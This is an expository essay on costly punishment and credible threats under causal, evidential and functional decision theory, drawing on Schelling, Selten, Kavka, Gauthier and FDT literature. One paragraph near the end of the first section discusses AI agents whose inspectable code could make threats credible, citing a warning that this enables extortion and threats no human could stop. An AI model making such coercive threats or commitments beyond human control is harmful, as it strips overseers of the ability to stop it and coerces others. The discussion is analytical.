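# Costly Punishment and Retaliation under Causal and Functional Decision Theory

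## Background: why a costly threat may not be believed

Costly punishment is harm done to a wrongdoer that also leaves the punisher worse off than letting the matter pass, such as suing over a debt smaller than the legal fees. People threaten it to prevent the wrong. Once the wrong has happened, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would only leave the victim worse off. Under causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they will bring about from now on, the victim should then let the matter pass. Under the newer functional decision theory, the victim should sometimes punish, because a wrongdoer able to predict the victim's decision would have taken it into account before acting.

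### The punishment game

The problem can be stated exactly as a game with two players, A and B, and two moves. A moves first and either cooperates or defects. If A cooperates, the game ends. If A defects, B sees this and either punishes A or does nothing.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| A defects, B lets it pass | 4 | −5 |
| A defects, B punishes | −2 | −6 |

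The payoffs cover everything the players care about, so the −6 already includes any satisfaction B takes in revenge. Both players know the payoffs, they meet only once, and nobody else is watching.

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move and works back, assuming a best choice at each point. B moves last and lets a defection pass, because punishing it would give B −6 instead of −5. A can foresee this, so A chooses between 0 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, and defects, which leaves B with −5. If A had expected punishment, A would have compared −2 for defecting with 0 for cooperating and cooperated, and B would have received 0. B ends up 5 worse off because A does not believe B would punish, although punishing would have lowered B's payoff by only 1.

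The threat can deter A even if A is not certain that B will punish. If A assigns probability q to punishment, defecting is worth 4(1 − q) − 2q, or 4 − 6q, to A. This is less than the 0 from cooperating only when q is greater than 2/3. The threshold, which depends only on A's payoffs, is A's gain from unpunished defection (4) divided by the sum of that gain and A's loss if punished (2). But if A knows that B reasons by backward induction, A assigns punishment a probability of zero.

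### Credible threats and precommitment

A threat is credible if its target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. *Credible Threats* (2025) separates two meanings of "threat", which can be a message or a harmful choice built into the situation, such as B's option to punish. In the punishment game, B has this option whether or not B mentions it. Announcing it beforehand adds little credibility, because after a defection B still gets −6 for punishing and −5 for not punishing.

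Game theorists did not always rule such threats out. Their central idea was the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. "A cooperates, and B would punish a defection" is a Nash equilibrium, because A would lose by defecting and B loses nothing by planning a punishment that never has to happen. But if A did defect, B would do better not to punish. In 1965, the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that begins at some possible move, including parts that play never reaches. In the punishment game, the only such equilibrium is for A to defect and B not to punish. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared, Mäler described the threats that this test rules out as empty,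 since it is not in the player's interest to carry them out when the time comes.

Selten was building on *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the book by the American economist Thomas Schelling that began the modern discussion of commitment. Myerson (2009) traces this influence in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. Earlier theorists had usually reduced a game to a single stage in which everyone picks a complete plan at once, which hides questions of timing and information. Those questions were central to Schelling's examples, and Selten and John Harsanyi later credited him with first pointing out the importance of being able to make a firm commitment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), also names Schelling's analysis as the inspiration for subgame perfection. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*,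 Schelling recalls that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding text of game theory rather than the text itself. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then gave him his examples.

Schelling (1980) reserves the word "threat" for cases like B's, where the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry it out. If punishing a defection gave B −4 instead of −6, B would want to punish, and telling A so would only be a "warning". Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill declared that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had needed to consider whether this was the right policy. Going to war over an attack on Poland was a different kind of decision, and a government that threatens such a war as a deterrent has to work at being believed.

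Punishment hurts A much more than it hurts B (A drops 6 points, from 4 to −2, and B drops 1), but Schelling rejects this difference as a reason to believe B's threat. At the last move B compares only its own payoffs, so it won't punish if it would lose any points by doing so. If A did believe the threat, however, it would work even if B would lose a hundred points by punishing, because B would never have to do it.

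B needs precommitment, an earlier step that removes the option of not following through or makes it worse for B. Schelling describes several kinds. B can make backing down impossible, like a driver going too fast to stop. B can hand the decision to someone else who will want to punish. Or B can attach a penalty to backing down. In the punishment game, any penalty greater than 1 is enough, because letting a defection pass would then leave B with less than −6, the payoff from punishing, instead of −5. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, has a similar list, with irrevocable binding and forfeits at the top. Ellsberg adds that a threatener can also work on the other side's beliefs, by making the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener or by appearing (or being) irrational.

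Commitment is a gamble, since A may defect anyway, perhaps because A misheard the threat or B misjudged A's payoffs. Schelling works out when the gamble is worth taking, and his reasoning applies to these numbers. Suppose that a fraction P of the players in A's position will defect whatever B does, and that the rest respond to incentives. Without a commitment, B can expect −5. If B commits to always punish defection, B can expect −6P, which is better as long as P is below 5/6. B can do slightly better by committing to punish with a probability just above 2/3, which still deters the players who respond to incentives but requires B to punish less often. That commitment is worth making as long as P is below about 0.88. So B should want to be bound even if most threats fail, because a successful threat saves B 5 and carrying one out loses B at most 1.

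It is hard to make B's commitment binding because, after a defection, both players would like to cancel the punishment. Cancelling it would leave B better off by 1 and A by 6. Any loophole that A can see in advance makes A think punishment is less likely. Schelling also thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. He imagined a society in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, which would solve B's problem.

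### Three decision theories

So far, "best choice" has meant the choice with the better payoff from that move onward, which is an assumption about rationality that decision theorists dispute. Expected utility theorists agree that an agent should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the act with the highest total, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. The formulas below are adapted from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). In them, V is the value of the outcome, x is everything the agent has observed, a is an act under consideration, and E is the probability-weighted average.

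Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, given everything already observed. The agent picks the a that maximizes

E(V | x, a),

the expected value given that x has happened and that the agent does a.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal consequences are best from now on. The agent maximizes

E(V | x, do(a)).

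The "do" marks an intervention. The agent imagines setting the act to a, lets the act's effects change, and holds everything else fixed.

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or both the opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that the box is full and yields $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both, because the choice cannot change the contents and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*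 describes this as a contest between efficacy and auspiciousness, and defends efficacy on the grounds that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at signs of one.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule of choosing the output of one's decision procedure that has the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The agent maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)),

where FDT(x) stands for whatever the agent's own procedure produces when given the observations x. (The full version also lists the agent's model of the world as an input.) The formula resembles the causal one, but the intervention falls on the answer to a calculation instead of on a bodily movement. In Newcomb's problem an accurate prediction changes along with that answer, and an FDT agent takes one box.

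Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the link between two events that both depend on the output of the same decision procedure. They illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, because both displays depend on the same sum. An agent and an accurate predictor of that agent are linked in the same way, through the agent's decision procedure instead of a sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* applies the idea to an opponent who runs only a close approximation of the agent's procedure. The link also remains, though it is weaker, when a predictor sometimes errs.

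If both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one would not change the other. FDT does not treat a mere correlation like this as something a decision can affect, so it differs from EDT as well as from CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer. CDT and FDT agents both smoke because the lesion is not a prediction of anyone's decision.

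After A defects, a CDT agent in B's place compares −6 for punishing with −5 for letting the defection pass, and lets it pass. An EDT agent does the same, because B has already seen the defection and punishing can no longer be evidence that A cooperated. The comparison is less simple for an FDT agent, because A may have based its defection on a prediction of how B's procedure responds to defections. In that case, A would have moved differently had the procedure responded differently. We have to calculate how accurate the prediction must be for this to make punishing the better response. If A made no prediction and would have defected regardless, only B's own act depends on B's procedure, and all three agents let the defection pass.

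The disagreement concerns only a B who reaches the last move unbound. Before A moves, a CDT agent in B's position wants to precommit. Binding itself would cause A to cooperate and raise B's payoff from −5 to 0, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 5 for a device that binds it. Causal decision theorists can treat dispositions the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this concession exposes a flaw in CDT, and that an agent should act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act.

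These questions are not settled. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still names EDT and CDT as the two most influential schools, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes while calling FDT an interesting alternative. FDT also has a foundational gap. Statisticians have methods for discovering what causes what, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a comparable method for discovering what subjunctively depends on what. In the punishment game, we can stipulate that A predicts B, but applying FDT outside the game requires finding out whether such a dependence exists.

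### Where the disagreement might disappear

In the punishment game, a CDT agent lets the defection pass because punishing brings no later benefit. Real victims, however, often have later partners who will hear about what they did. Schelling gives the example of an insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. He also takes an example from a nineteenth-century history of India. The bards of Gujarat guarded treasure by threatening to kill themselves if robbers approached, and they kept their word because their caste's standing depended on it. Once the future benefit of having punished exceeds its cost, which is 1 in this game, CDT recommends punishment too. The two theories then differ only when nobody is watching or no later dealings will follow, so it matters how common and how important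 those cases are.

The other question is whether any gap between the two theories remains among AI agents. If one agent can read another's code, it may be able to predict the other's decisions far better than people predict each other, and the functional argument for punishing depends on accurate prediction. But software that others can inspect might also come close to Schelling's "cross my heart", and a CDT agent with an easy way to bind itself would use it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments may also allow credible threats, and so make it easier to extort concessions that the target would not otherwise owe or give. Even a threat meant only to deter may be credible only to the extent that no human can stop it from being carried out, including after a false alarm.

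## When functional reasoning recommends punishing

Suppose A has defected and B, who made no binding commitment, must now choose whether to punish. As before, a CDT agent in B's place lets the defection pass, since −5 is better than −6. This holds even if A predicted B's choice perfectly, because nothing B does now can causally affect A's earlier move.

### What seeing the defection changes

An EDT agent also leaves the defection unpunished, even though it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because its choice is evidence about an earlier prediction. In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without knowing what the opaque box contains, whereas B has already seen A's move. If B had to choose its response before seeing that move, choosing to punish defection would be evidence that A would cooperate, and an EDT agent facing an accurate predictor would choose it.

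Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case with a similar structure, the transparent Newcomb problem. One box always holds $1,000, and this time the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, who is still right 99 percent of the time, has put $1,000,000 in the other box only if they predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. A CDT agent that sees both boxes full takes both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent takes only one box in the ordinary version, but here it also takes both, because its choice cannot be evidence about contents it can already see.

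An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. In its formula, E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)), the observation x appears only as an input to the procedure, and the agent does not condition on it. Seeing a full box settles which output the agent is choosing, namely its procedure's response to a full box. The agent then works out what would follow from each possible response, including what the predictor would have done. If the response is to take one box, the predictor probably fills it, and the agent expects $990,010. If the response is to take both, the predictor probably leaves the second box empty, and the agent expects $11,000. (Both figures assume that the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the other box is empty.)

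An FDT agent in B's place reasons the same way about a defection. It accepts that A defected, but when it imagines its procedure punishing defections, it imagines a world in which A probably foresaw this and cooperated.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two differences between FDT and CDT. An FDT agent counts logical as well as physical dependence, and it is "updateless", meaning that it evaluates its policy without conditioning on what it has observed. They find that updatelessness explains why FDT takes one box in the transparent Newcomb problem. An updateless version of CDT would also take one box, because the agent's policy is one of the physical causes of the prediction. A version of FDT that conditioned on seeing the full box would take both.

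The same holds in the punishment game, as long as A predicts B by examining B. An updateless CDT agent would punish, but an FDT agent that conditioned on the defection would not. So the disagreement over punishing is mainly about whether B should disregard what it has seen. Logical dependence is essential only when B's policy has no physical effect on A, for example when A is a copy of B and reasons as B does.

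Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy instead of a single output. The two versions can recommend different actions in some problems with several agents, but they recommend the same action here because B has only one situation to respond to.

### How accurate the prediction must be

Suppose A is a responsive opponent, who would cooperate after predicting punishment and defect after predicting no punishment. Suppose also that A's prediction is correct with probability p, whichever response B's procedure gives. B's payoffs are then as follows.

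| Output of B's procedure after a defection | A predicts it correctly (probability p) | A predicts it wrongly (probability 1 − p) | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | A cooperates: 0 | A defects, B punishes: −6 | −6(1 − p) |
| Let it pass | A defects, B lets it pass: −5 | A cooperates: 0 | −5p |

Punishing is better when −6(1 − p) is greater than −5p, or when p is above 6/11 (about 0.55). If A is right nine times out of ten, B expects −0.6 from punishing and −4.5 from letting defections pass. If A is only guessing (p = 1/2), B expects −3 from punishing and −2.5 from letting defections pass, so the FDT agent lets the defection pass.

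A "correct" prediction here has to be about how B would respond if A defected, not about whether B will in fact punish. If A predicted that B would in fact punish, and cooperated because of it, B would have nothing to punish and the prediction would be false. MacDermott and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in the transparent Newcomb problem, where an agent could falsify every prediction by resolving to take one box only if that box was empty. They address this by making the prediction depend on the agent's policy rather than on the act the agent performs.

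The threshold of 6/11 also assumes that A acts on its prediction. The first section showed that A gains by cooperating only if it thinks the probability of punishment is above 2/3. If A starts by giving punishment a probability of 1/2 and then predicts punishment with accuracy p, it ends up giving punishment a probability of p. So when p is between 6/11 and 2/3, B would do well to punish if A acted on its prediction, but an A with no other information would not trust the prediction enough to cooperate. The functional argument for punishing therefore applies to such an A only when p is above 2/3.

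Let L be B's loss from an unpunished defection and c the further cost of punishing it. The same comparison shows that an FDT agent punishes when

p > (L + c) / (2L + c).

The right-hand side is close to 1/2 when c, the loss B takes on by punishing, is near 0, and it rises towards 1 as c grows. With L = 5 and c = 95, punishing leaves B at −100 and the threshold is 100/105, or about 0.95. Schelling's remark that a believed threat works however much it would hurt the threatener is therefore true only if A's predictions never fail. Otherwise B sometimes has to carry out the threat, so a threat that would hurt B badly requires a very accurate predictor.

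Yudkowsky and Soares find the same sensitivity to error in a problem they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing both the blackmailer and the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only on predicting that the victim would pay. Refusing to pay corresponds to punishing in our game, since it hurts both parties and leaves the victim worse off than giving in. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. Once the error rate passes 0.1 percent, it pays. (The paper's own example of too high a rate is 0.011 percent, apparently a slip for 0.11.)

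An FDT agent who refuses blackmail does so even while holding the letter and knowing that the blackmailer mispredicted it. B is in the same position when it punishes. If every opponent is responsive, B only ever punishes defections by opponents who mispredicted it, and philosophers disagree about whether carrying out the threat is then rational.

### Opponents who would defect anyway

Some opponents don't respond to predictions at all. Suppose that a share s of the players B might meet are responsive and that the rest defect whatever they expect. Against the second group, punishing always costs B 1 and gains nothing. Averaged over both groups, B's expected payoff is

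- −6s(1 − p) − 6(1 − s) if its procedure punishes, and
- −5sp − 5(1 − s) if its procedure lets defections pass.

The first is greater when s exceeds 1/(11p − 5). This threshold is 1/6 with a perfect predictor and about 0.20 when p = 0.9. When p = 0.6, B needs about 63 percent of its possible opponents to be responsive, and when p = 6/11, it needs all of them to be.

The figure of 1/6 matches the earlier result that precommitting is worthwhile as long as fewer than 5/6 of opponents would defect whatever B did. An FDT agent facing a perfect predictor punishes under the same condition, without having to precommit.

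Punishment is again much harder to justify when c is large. If c is 95, more than 95 percent of opponents must be responsive even against a perfect predictor, because punishing someone who could not have been deterred now loses the punisher 95 instead of 1.

When deciding whether to punish, B has to use the share of responsive players among everyone it might have met, which is much higher than the share among those who defect. Suppose half of all opponents are responsive and p is 0.9. An FDT agent then punishes, which gives it −3.3 on average, compared with −4.75 if it didn't. The defections it meets come from the unresponsive half and from the one responsive player in ten who mispredicts, so about 91 percent of those it punishes would have defected anyway. The benefit comes from the responsive players who correctly predict that it will punish and so don't defect.

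If B could recognize an unresponsive opponent, it would choose its best response to that opponent separately. B would let the defection pass, because punishing such an opponent would deter nobody. This would give other players a motive to make themselves unresponsive too.

An FDT agent bears the cost of punishing only because the same output of its procedure prevents enough other defections, so FDT does not recommend revenge for its own sake. The agent stops punishing when A cannot predict it well or would not care. FDT does not reward kindness either. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, put FDT agents into one-off prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some opponents always cooperated, some always defected, and some were other FDT agents. Each player received a signal of the other's type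 that was right 90 percent of the time. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal pointed to another FDT agent. They defected against apparent defectors, and against apparent cooperators too, because an unconditional cooperator's choice did not depend on theirs.

### A reputation that costs something at once

Topper also connects the functional argument to the more familiar idea of reputation. Ordinarily, an agent's reputation is what later partners infer from its past acts, so an act can only help or hurt it in later rounds. But if others can partly see how an agent makes decisions, its plans for the current round affect how they treat it in that round. Topper calls the result an "instantaneous reputational cost".

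His example is Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem. A driver finds someone stranded in a desert and will rescue them only if the driver predicts they will pay $1,000 once they reach town, where nothing can force them to. Suppose the driver predicts correctly 70 percent of the time and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A traveller whose decision procedure leads to paying then expects to lose $300,700, while one whose procedure leads to refusing expects to lose $700,000. The refuser expects to lose more because the driver is more likely to leave them in the desert, before any payment is due.

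In the punishment game, B likewise loses 5 whenever A sees that B will let defections pass and therefore defects. This doesn't require B to have a history or future partners, only that A can predict B's behavior to some extent. A CDT agent in B's position may know all this, but it can't count the loss as a reason to punish, because A has already judged the agent by the time it chooses.

Topper tested whether this kind of reasoning gives agents an advantage by simulating a population playing the transparent Newcomb problem. The population began with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent played 100 rounds against a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time. The larger reward was 10,000 and the smaller 1,000. The program then copied 1 percent of the agents, favouring high earners, and removed 1 percent, with low earners most at risk. It also made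 a few random changes of type. FDT spread so quickly over 100 generations that, according to Topper, a population starting with only CDT agents would have a similar mix after 200.

He then randomized the rewards (from 1 to 1,000,000) and the predictor's accuracy (from 0.5 to 1), and he reports the first six runs of 500 generations each. FDT quickly dominated in three of them, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 0.689. The other three do not count against FDT, because when the predictor is too weak, or the smaller reward too close to the larger, an FDT agent takes both boxes just as a CDT agent does, and neither has an advantage.

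These results add only limited evidence. With the original settings, an agent that takes one box when both are full earns 9,910 per round on average, and one that takes both earns 1,100. Since agents reproduce according to their earnings, the first type was bound to spread. The simulation confirms the arithmetic and shows that the advantage does not depend on perfect prediction, but it cannot show that real agents face predictors like this one. Topper argues that people often face such predictors, because they can judge one another's trustworthiness a little better than chance.

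None of the three games he simulated involves punishment. (The third is a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess.) Replacing L + c with the larger reward and c with the smaller turns the punishment game's accuracy threshold into that of the transparent Newcomb problem. But an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind can usually see the million that this policy earned it, whereas an agent who punishes always does so after its policy has failed to prevent the wrong.

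The predictor in Topper's simulation is also a fixed part of the environment and has no payoffs, whereas A in a punishment game does. If players in A's position also multiplied according to their earnings, their responsiveness could rise or fall as the game went on, and the share s would no longer be constant.

### Which events depend on a decision

All the calculations above assume that we know how A's prediction would change if B's procedure gave a different output. We can't learn this from A's record of accurate predictions alone. Suppose 90 percent of the people in B's town let defections pass, and A, knowing this, predicts that everyone from there will do so. A is right 90 percent of the time. But if B's procedure punished instead, A would make the same prediction and defect anyway, so B should let the defection pass. The p in the formulas therefore measures how well A's prediction tracks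 B's procedure, and it may be much lower than A's overall success rate.

Real predictors would often mix the two. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes how someone could build a working Newcomb predictor today by using statistical patterns among people, without modelling anyone's reasoning in detail. It argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. A participant then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice causes the prediction, CDT would also recommend taking one box.

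This argument carries over to the punishment game. If B is A's simulation, punishing might cause the real A to cooperate and so raise the real B's payoff by at least 5, whereas if B is real, punishing lowers B's payoff by 1. A CDT agent that cares about the real B's payoff would punish whenever it gave the simulation a probability above 1/6. So the two theories may disagree less when the predictor is extremely accurate than when it is only moderately good.

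When A learns about B by observing or inspecting it, ordinary experiments can in principle measure how much A's behaviour depends on B's policy. For updateless CDT, MacDermott and colleagues describe assigning policies at random to similar agents and recording what happens to them. In our case, an experimenter would make some agents punish defections and others ignore them, then count how often opponents defected against each group. Updateless EDT would need only observations of agents who already have these policies. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers consider badly defined.

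No such experiment exists for purely logical dependence, so MacDermott and colleagues say FDT has an "epistemic problem". Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and their formula takes the relevant dependencies as an input. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that a full account would need a measure of how similar two algorithms are, since an opponent rarely runs exactly the same procedure.

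An FDT agent deciding whether to punish a defection asks what would happen if its procedure let the defection pass. But if its procedure in fact punishes, it does so as a matter of mathematics, and the question supposes something impossible. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes the resulting problems in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so from the supposition that B's procedure lets defections pass, one could derive both that A defects and that A cooperates. An agent that made this supposition while remaining certain of basic arithmetic would also have incoherent probabilities, because its other beliefs would logically rule out the supposition.

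Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even when its falsehood may turn out to be a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions, about how a predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output. Schwarz suggests that an agent could avoid the impossibility by supposing that it is the kind of agent who punishes, which is an ordinary possibility, whatever theory such an agent follows.

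It would still be unclear what else changes when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem. Schwarz asks whether we may hold its answers to other problems fixed. If B responded differently to a defection that costs 5, it might also respond differently to one that costs 50. In that case, the argument for punishing one opponent could depend on deterring quite different ones, and all the thresholds above would need revising.

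The forum post *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposes a simpler test. As one commenter summarizes it, a correlation counts only if it would persist when the agent's source code changed. The test would exclude the forecast based on B's home town, since changing B's code would break the match between the forecast and B's behaviour. The commenter liked the idea but called it imperfect, partly because FDT is supposed to apply to humans too.

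More recent formal work makes the assumption explicit but still depends on it. Game theorists normally evaluate a change in one player's policy by holding the other players' policies fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead evaluates such a change using a "dependency distribution", which specifies how the agents' policies may be related. For the punishment game, this distribution would have to specify how likely A is to cooperate under each of B's possible policies, and those probabilities would determine whether B should punish.

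## The philosophical dispute over carrying out a failed threat

Long before anyone proposed FDT, philosophers were arguing about whether someone in B's position should punish. Their usual example was nuclear deterrence. A government may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, even though retaliating would only add to the destruction.

### Kavka's paradox

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its leaders can't safely bluff, because leaks or spies might expose them, so they have to mean the threat. If they do, the attack will very probably never come. But if it came, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race. The leaders know in advance that they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

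It therefore seems right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out. This conflicts with the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka finds this principle, at least implicitly, in writers from Abelard and Aquinas to Kant and Sidgwick. He thinks it seems obvious because most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. But the intention to retaliate also has its own effect on the enemy, and when it deters the enemy as hoped, the retaliation never happens. A person can want to have this intention without wanting to retaliate.

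Kavka argues that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate just by resolving or pledging to, because a rational intention has to rest on one's own view of the reasons for the act, and here all those reasons count against retaliating. A vengeful person could form the intention. Kavka concludes that a good person might therefore have a duty to corrupt themselves, for example through re-education that left them caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. He compares this to Schelling's idea of handing the decision to someone eager to punish, who in this case is the threatener's own future self.

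The punishment game raises the same problem without the moral question. B ranks the outcomes in the same order as the threatened nation in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), a commentary on the nuclear case. If B can't intend to do something it expects to have good reason not to do, B can't form the intention that would protect it.

In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), David Lewis describes two ways out of the paradox. Anthony Kenny held that forming the intention is wrong after all, while David Gauthier held that carrying it out is right.

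### Gauthier's two answers

In 1984 Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it was rational to form the intention to do it, and that forming an intention is rational if doing so has the highest expected payoff, including its effect on other people. Suppose A is certain to defect if B doesn't intend to punish, and that a sincere intention deters A with probability d. Forming the intention is then rational if d is above 1/6, the same threshold as for precommitment. If A defects anyway, Gauthier's view implies that B should punish, even if B expected the threat to fail. With d at 0.2, the threat fails four times out of five, but B's expected payoff is −4.8, compared with −5 without the intention.

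Brams and Kilgour, who also wrote about deterrence, thought Gauthier's reasoning made sense only if precommitments ensured that the threatener would carry out the threat. But a threatener bound in that way has no decision left to make, and Gauthier was trying to explain why someone who could still back down should carry out the threat.

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up this view. He argues that someone whose threat has failed issued it because they believed it was their best course, but now knows that they would have done better without it. Carrying out the threat would ignore this knowledge. He therefore proposed a stricter test. Fulfilling an intention is rational only if one expects to end up better off by fulfilling it than if one had never formed it, and forming an intention is rational only if one expects it to pass this test when the time comes. B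 gets −6 by punishing and would have had −5 without the threat, so B should not punish. Almost any threat fails this test, since a threat in Gauthier's sense commits the threatener to something worse for them than giving in.

Assurances usually pass Gauthier's test, which compares carrying out a commitment with never having made it. Gauthier adapts an example from Hume, in which two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crops ripen first wants help now and offers to return it later, but is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so reputation doesn't matter. Suppose receiving help adds 3 to a farmer's payoff and giving it subtracts 1. Once the neighbour has helped, the first farmer gets 3 by leaving and 2 by returning the favour. A CDT agent would leave, and a neighbour who foresaw this would never help, so the agent would get 0. Under Gauthier's test, the farmer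 should return the favour, because 2 is better than the 0 they would have had without offering the assurance.

A threat succeeds when the threatener never has to act on it, so someone carrying out a threat has not received what they wanted from it. Someone keeping an assurance normally has, because an assurance succeeds when the person who gave it has to act on it.

Gauthier's test still requires some acts that many people find absurd. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a rich scholar who is good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day. By morning the money is either in your account or not, and drinking can't change that. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational. Gauthier thought you should drink, because you are better off ill with the million than if you had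 never formed the intention.

Gauthier also allows some threats. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may lose it money on a particular occasion, even after counting the effect on its reputation, but Gauthier's test is whether the firm is better off now than if it had never adopted the policy. Suppose B has a policy of punishing defection and meets n opponents, all of whom would have defected without it, and one of whom defects anyway. B ends up with −6 in total, compared with −5n without the policy, so punishing passes the test if n is at least 2. If punishing reduced B's payoff by 95 instead of 1, B would end up with −100, and n would have to be more than 20. Gauthier rules out "apocalyptic" threats, whose failure would lose the threatener more than the whole policy could ever gain. In his view a rational agent can't sincerely make one,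 however unlikely it is to fail.

In our punishment game, however, the players meet only once. If B has no wider policy whose gains could offset the loss from punishing, then B should not punish the defection under Gauthier's 1994 test, just as under CDT.

### Assurances that might fail

Gauthier's test also rules out some assurances. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, imagines a partner who will be 80 percent likely to cooperate first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second, whatever the partner does. With the farmers' numbers, this commitment is worth an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1, or 1.4, compared with 0 for no commitment. But one time in five you would have to help a neighbour who had not helped you, which would leave you with −1, worse off than if you had never committed yourself. The commitment looks like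 an assurance but has the structure of a threat, so by Gauthier's test you can't rationally offer it.

Gauthier had noticed this problem in a similar example, where the value of the exchange depends on chance, and he dealt with it by appealing to policies. MacIntosh thinks it shows that the test is too cautious, because it protects people from an unlikely disaster by exposing them to a certain one. In the nuclear case, a government that can't threaten will be attacked. Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how well one's life goes when one uses it, and by that standard his earlier view seems better. If a threat in the punishment game works nine times out of ten, B's expected payoff is −0.6 if it can make the threat and −5 if it can't.

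MacIntosh admits that people's intuitions conflict. Someone who keeps a costly assurance can at least say that the arrangement left them better off, which someone who carries out a failed threat cannot say. He therefore looks for a contradiction in the later theory rather than relying on intuition. Suppose B could pay to be brainwashed into wanting to punish. The theory implies that B should do this, because B would benefit, and also that B should not, because B would end up with an intention it should not have.

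MacIntosh raises another objection, which he calls the reversion problem, to both of Gauthier's theories. Once A has seen B's intention and made its move, the intention can do no more good, and B would then do best to intend to leave the defection unpunished. If rational agents have whatever intentions are currently best for them, B will change its mind at that point. A can foresee this, so the threat won't deter A.

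MacIntosh's solution is for B to revise its aims before A moves, so that B wants to punish any defector whom the threat had made less likely to defect. If punishing such a defector were now worth −4 to B, for example, B would prefer it to the −5 from doing nothing. A would expect this and cooperate. If A defected anyway, B would have no reason to change its aims back, because it would by then want to punish. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational agent's desires would change like this without brainwashing, just as its beliefs change in response to new evidence.

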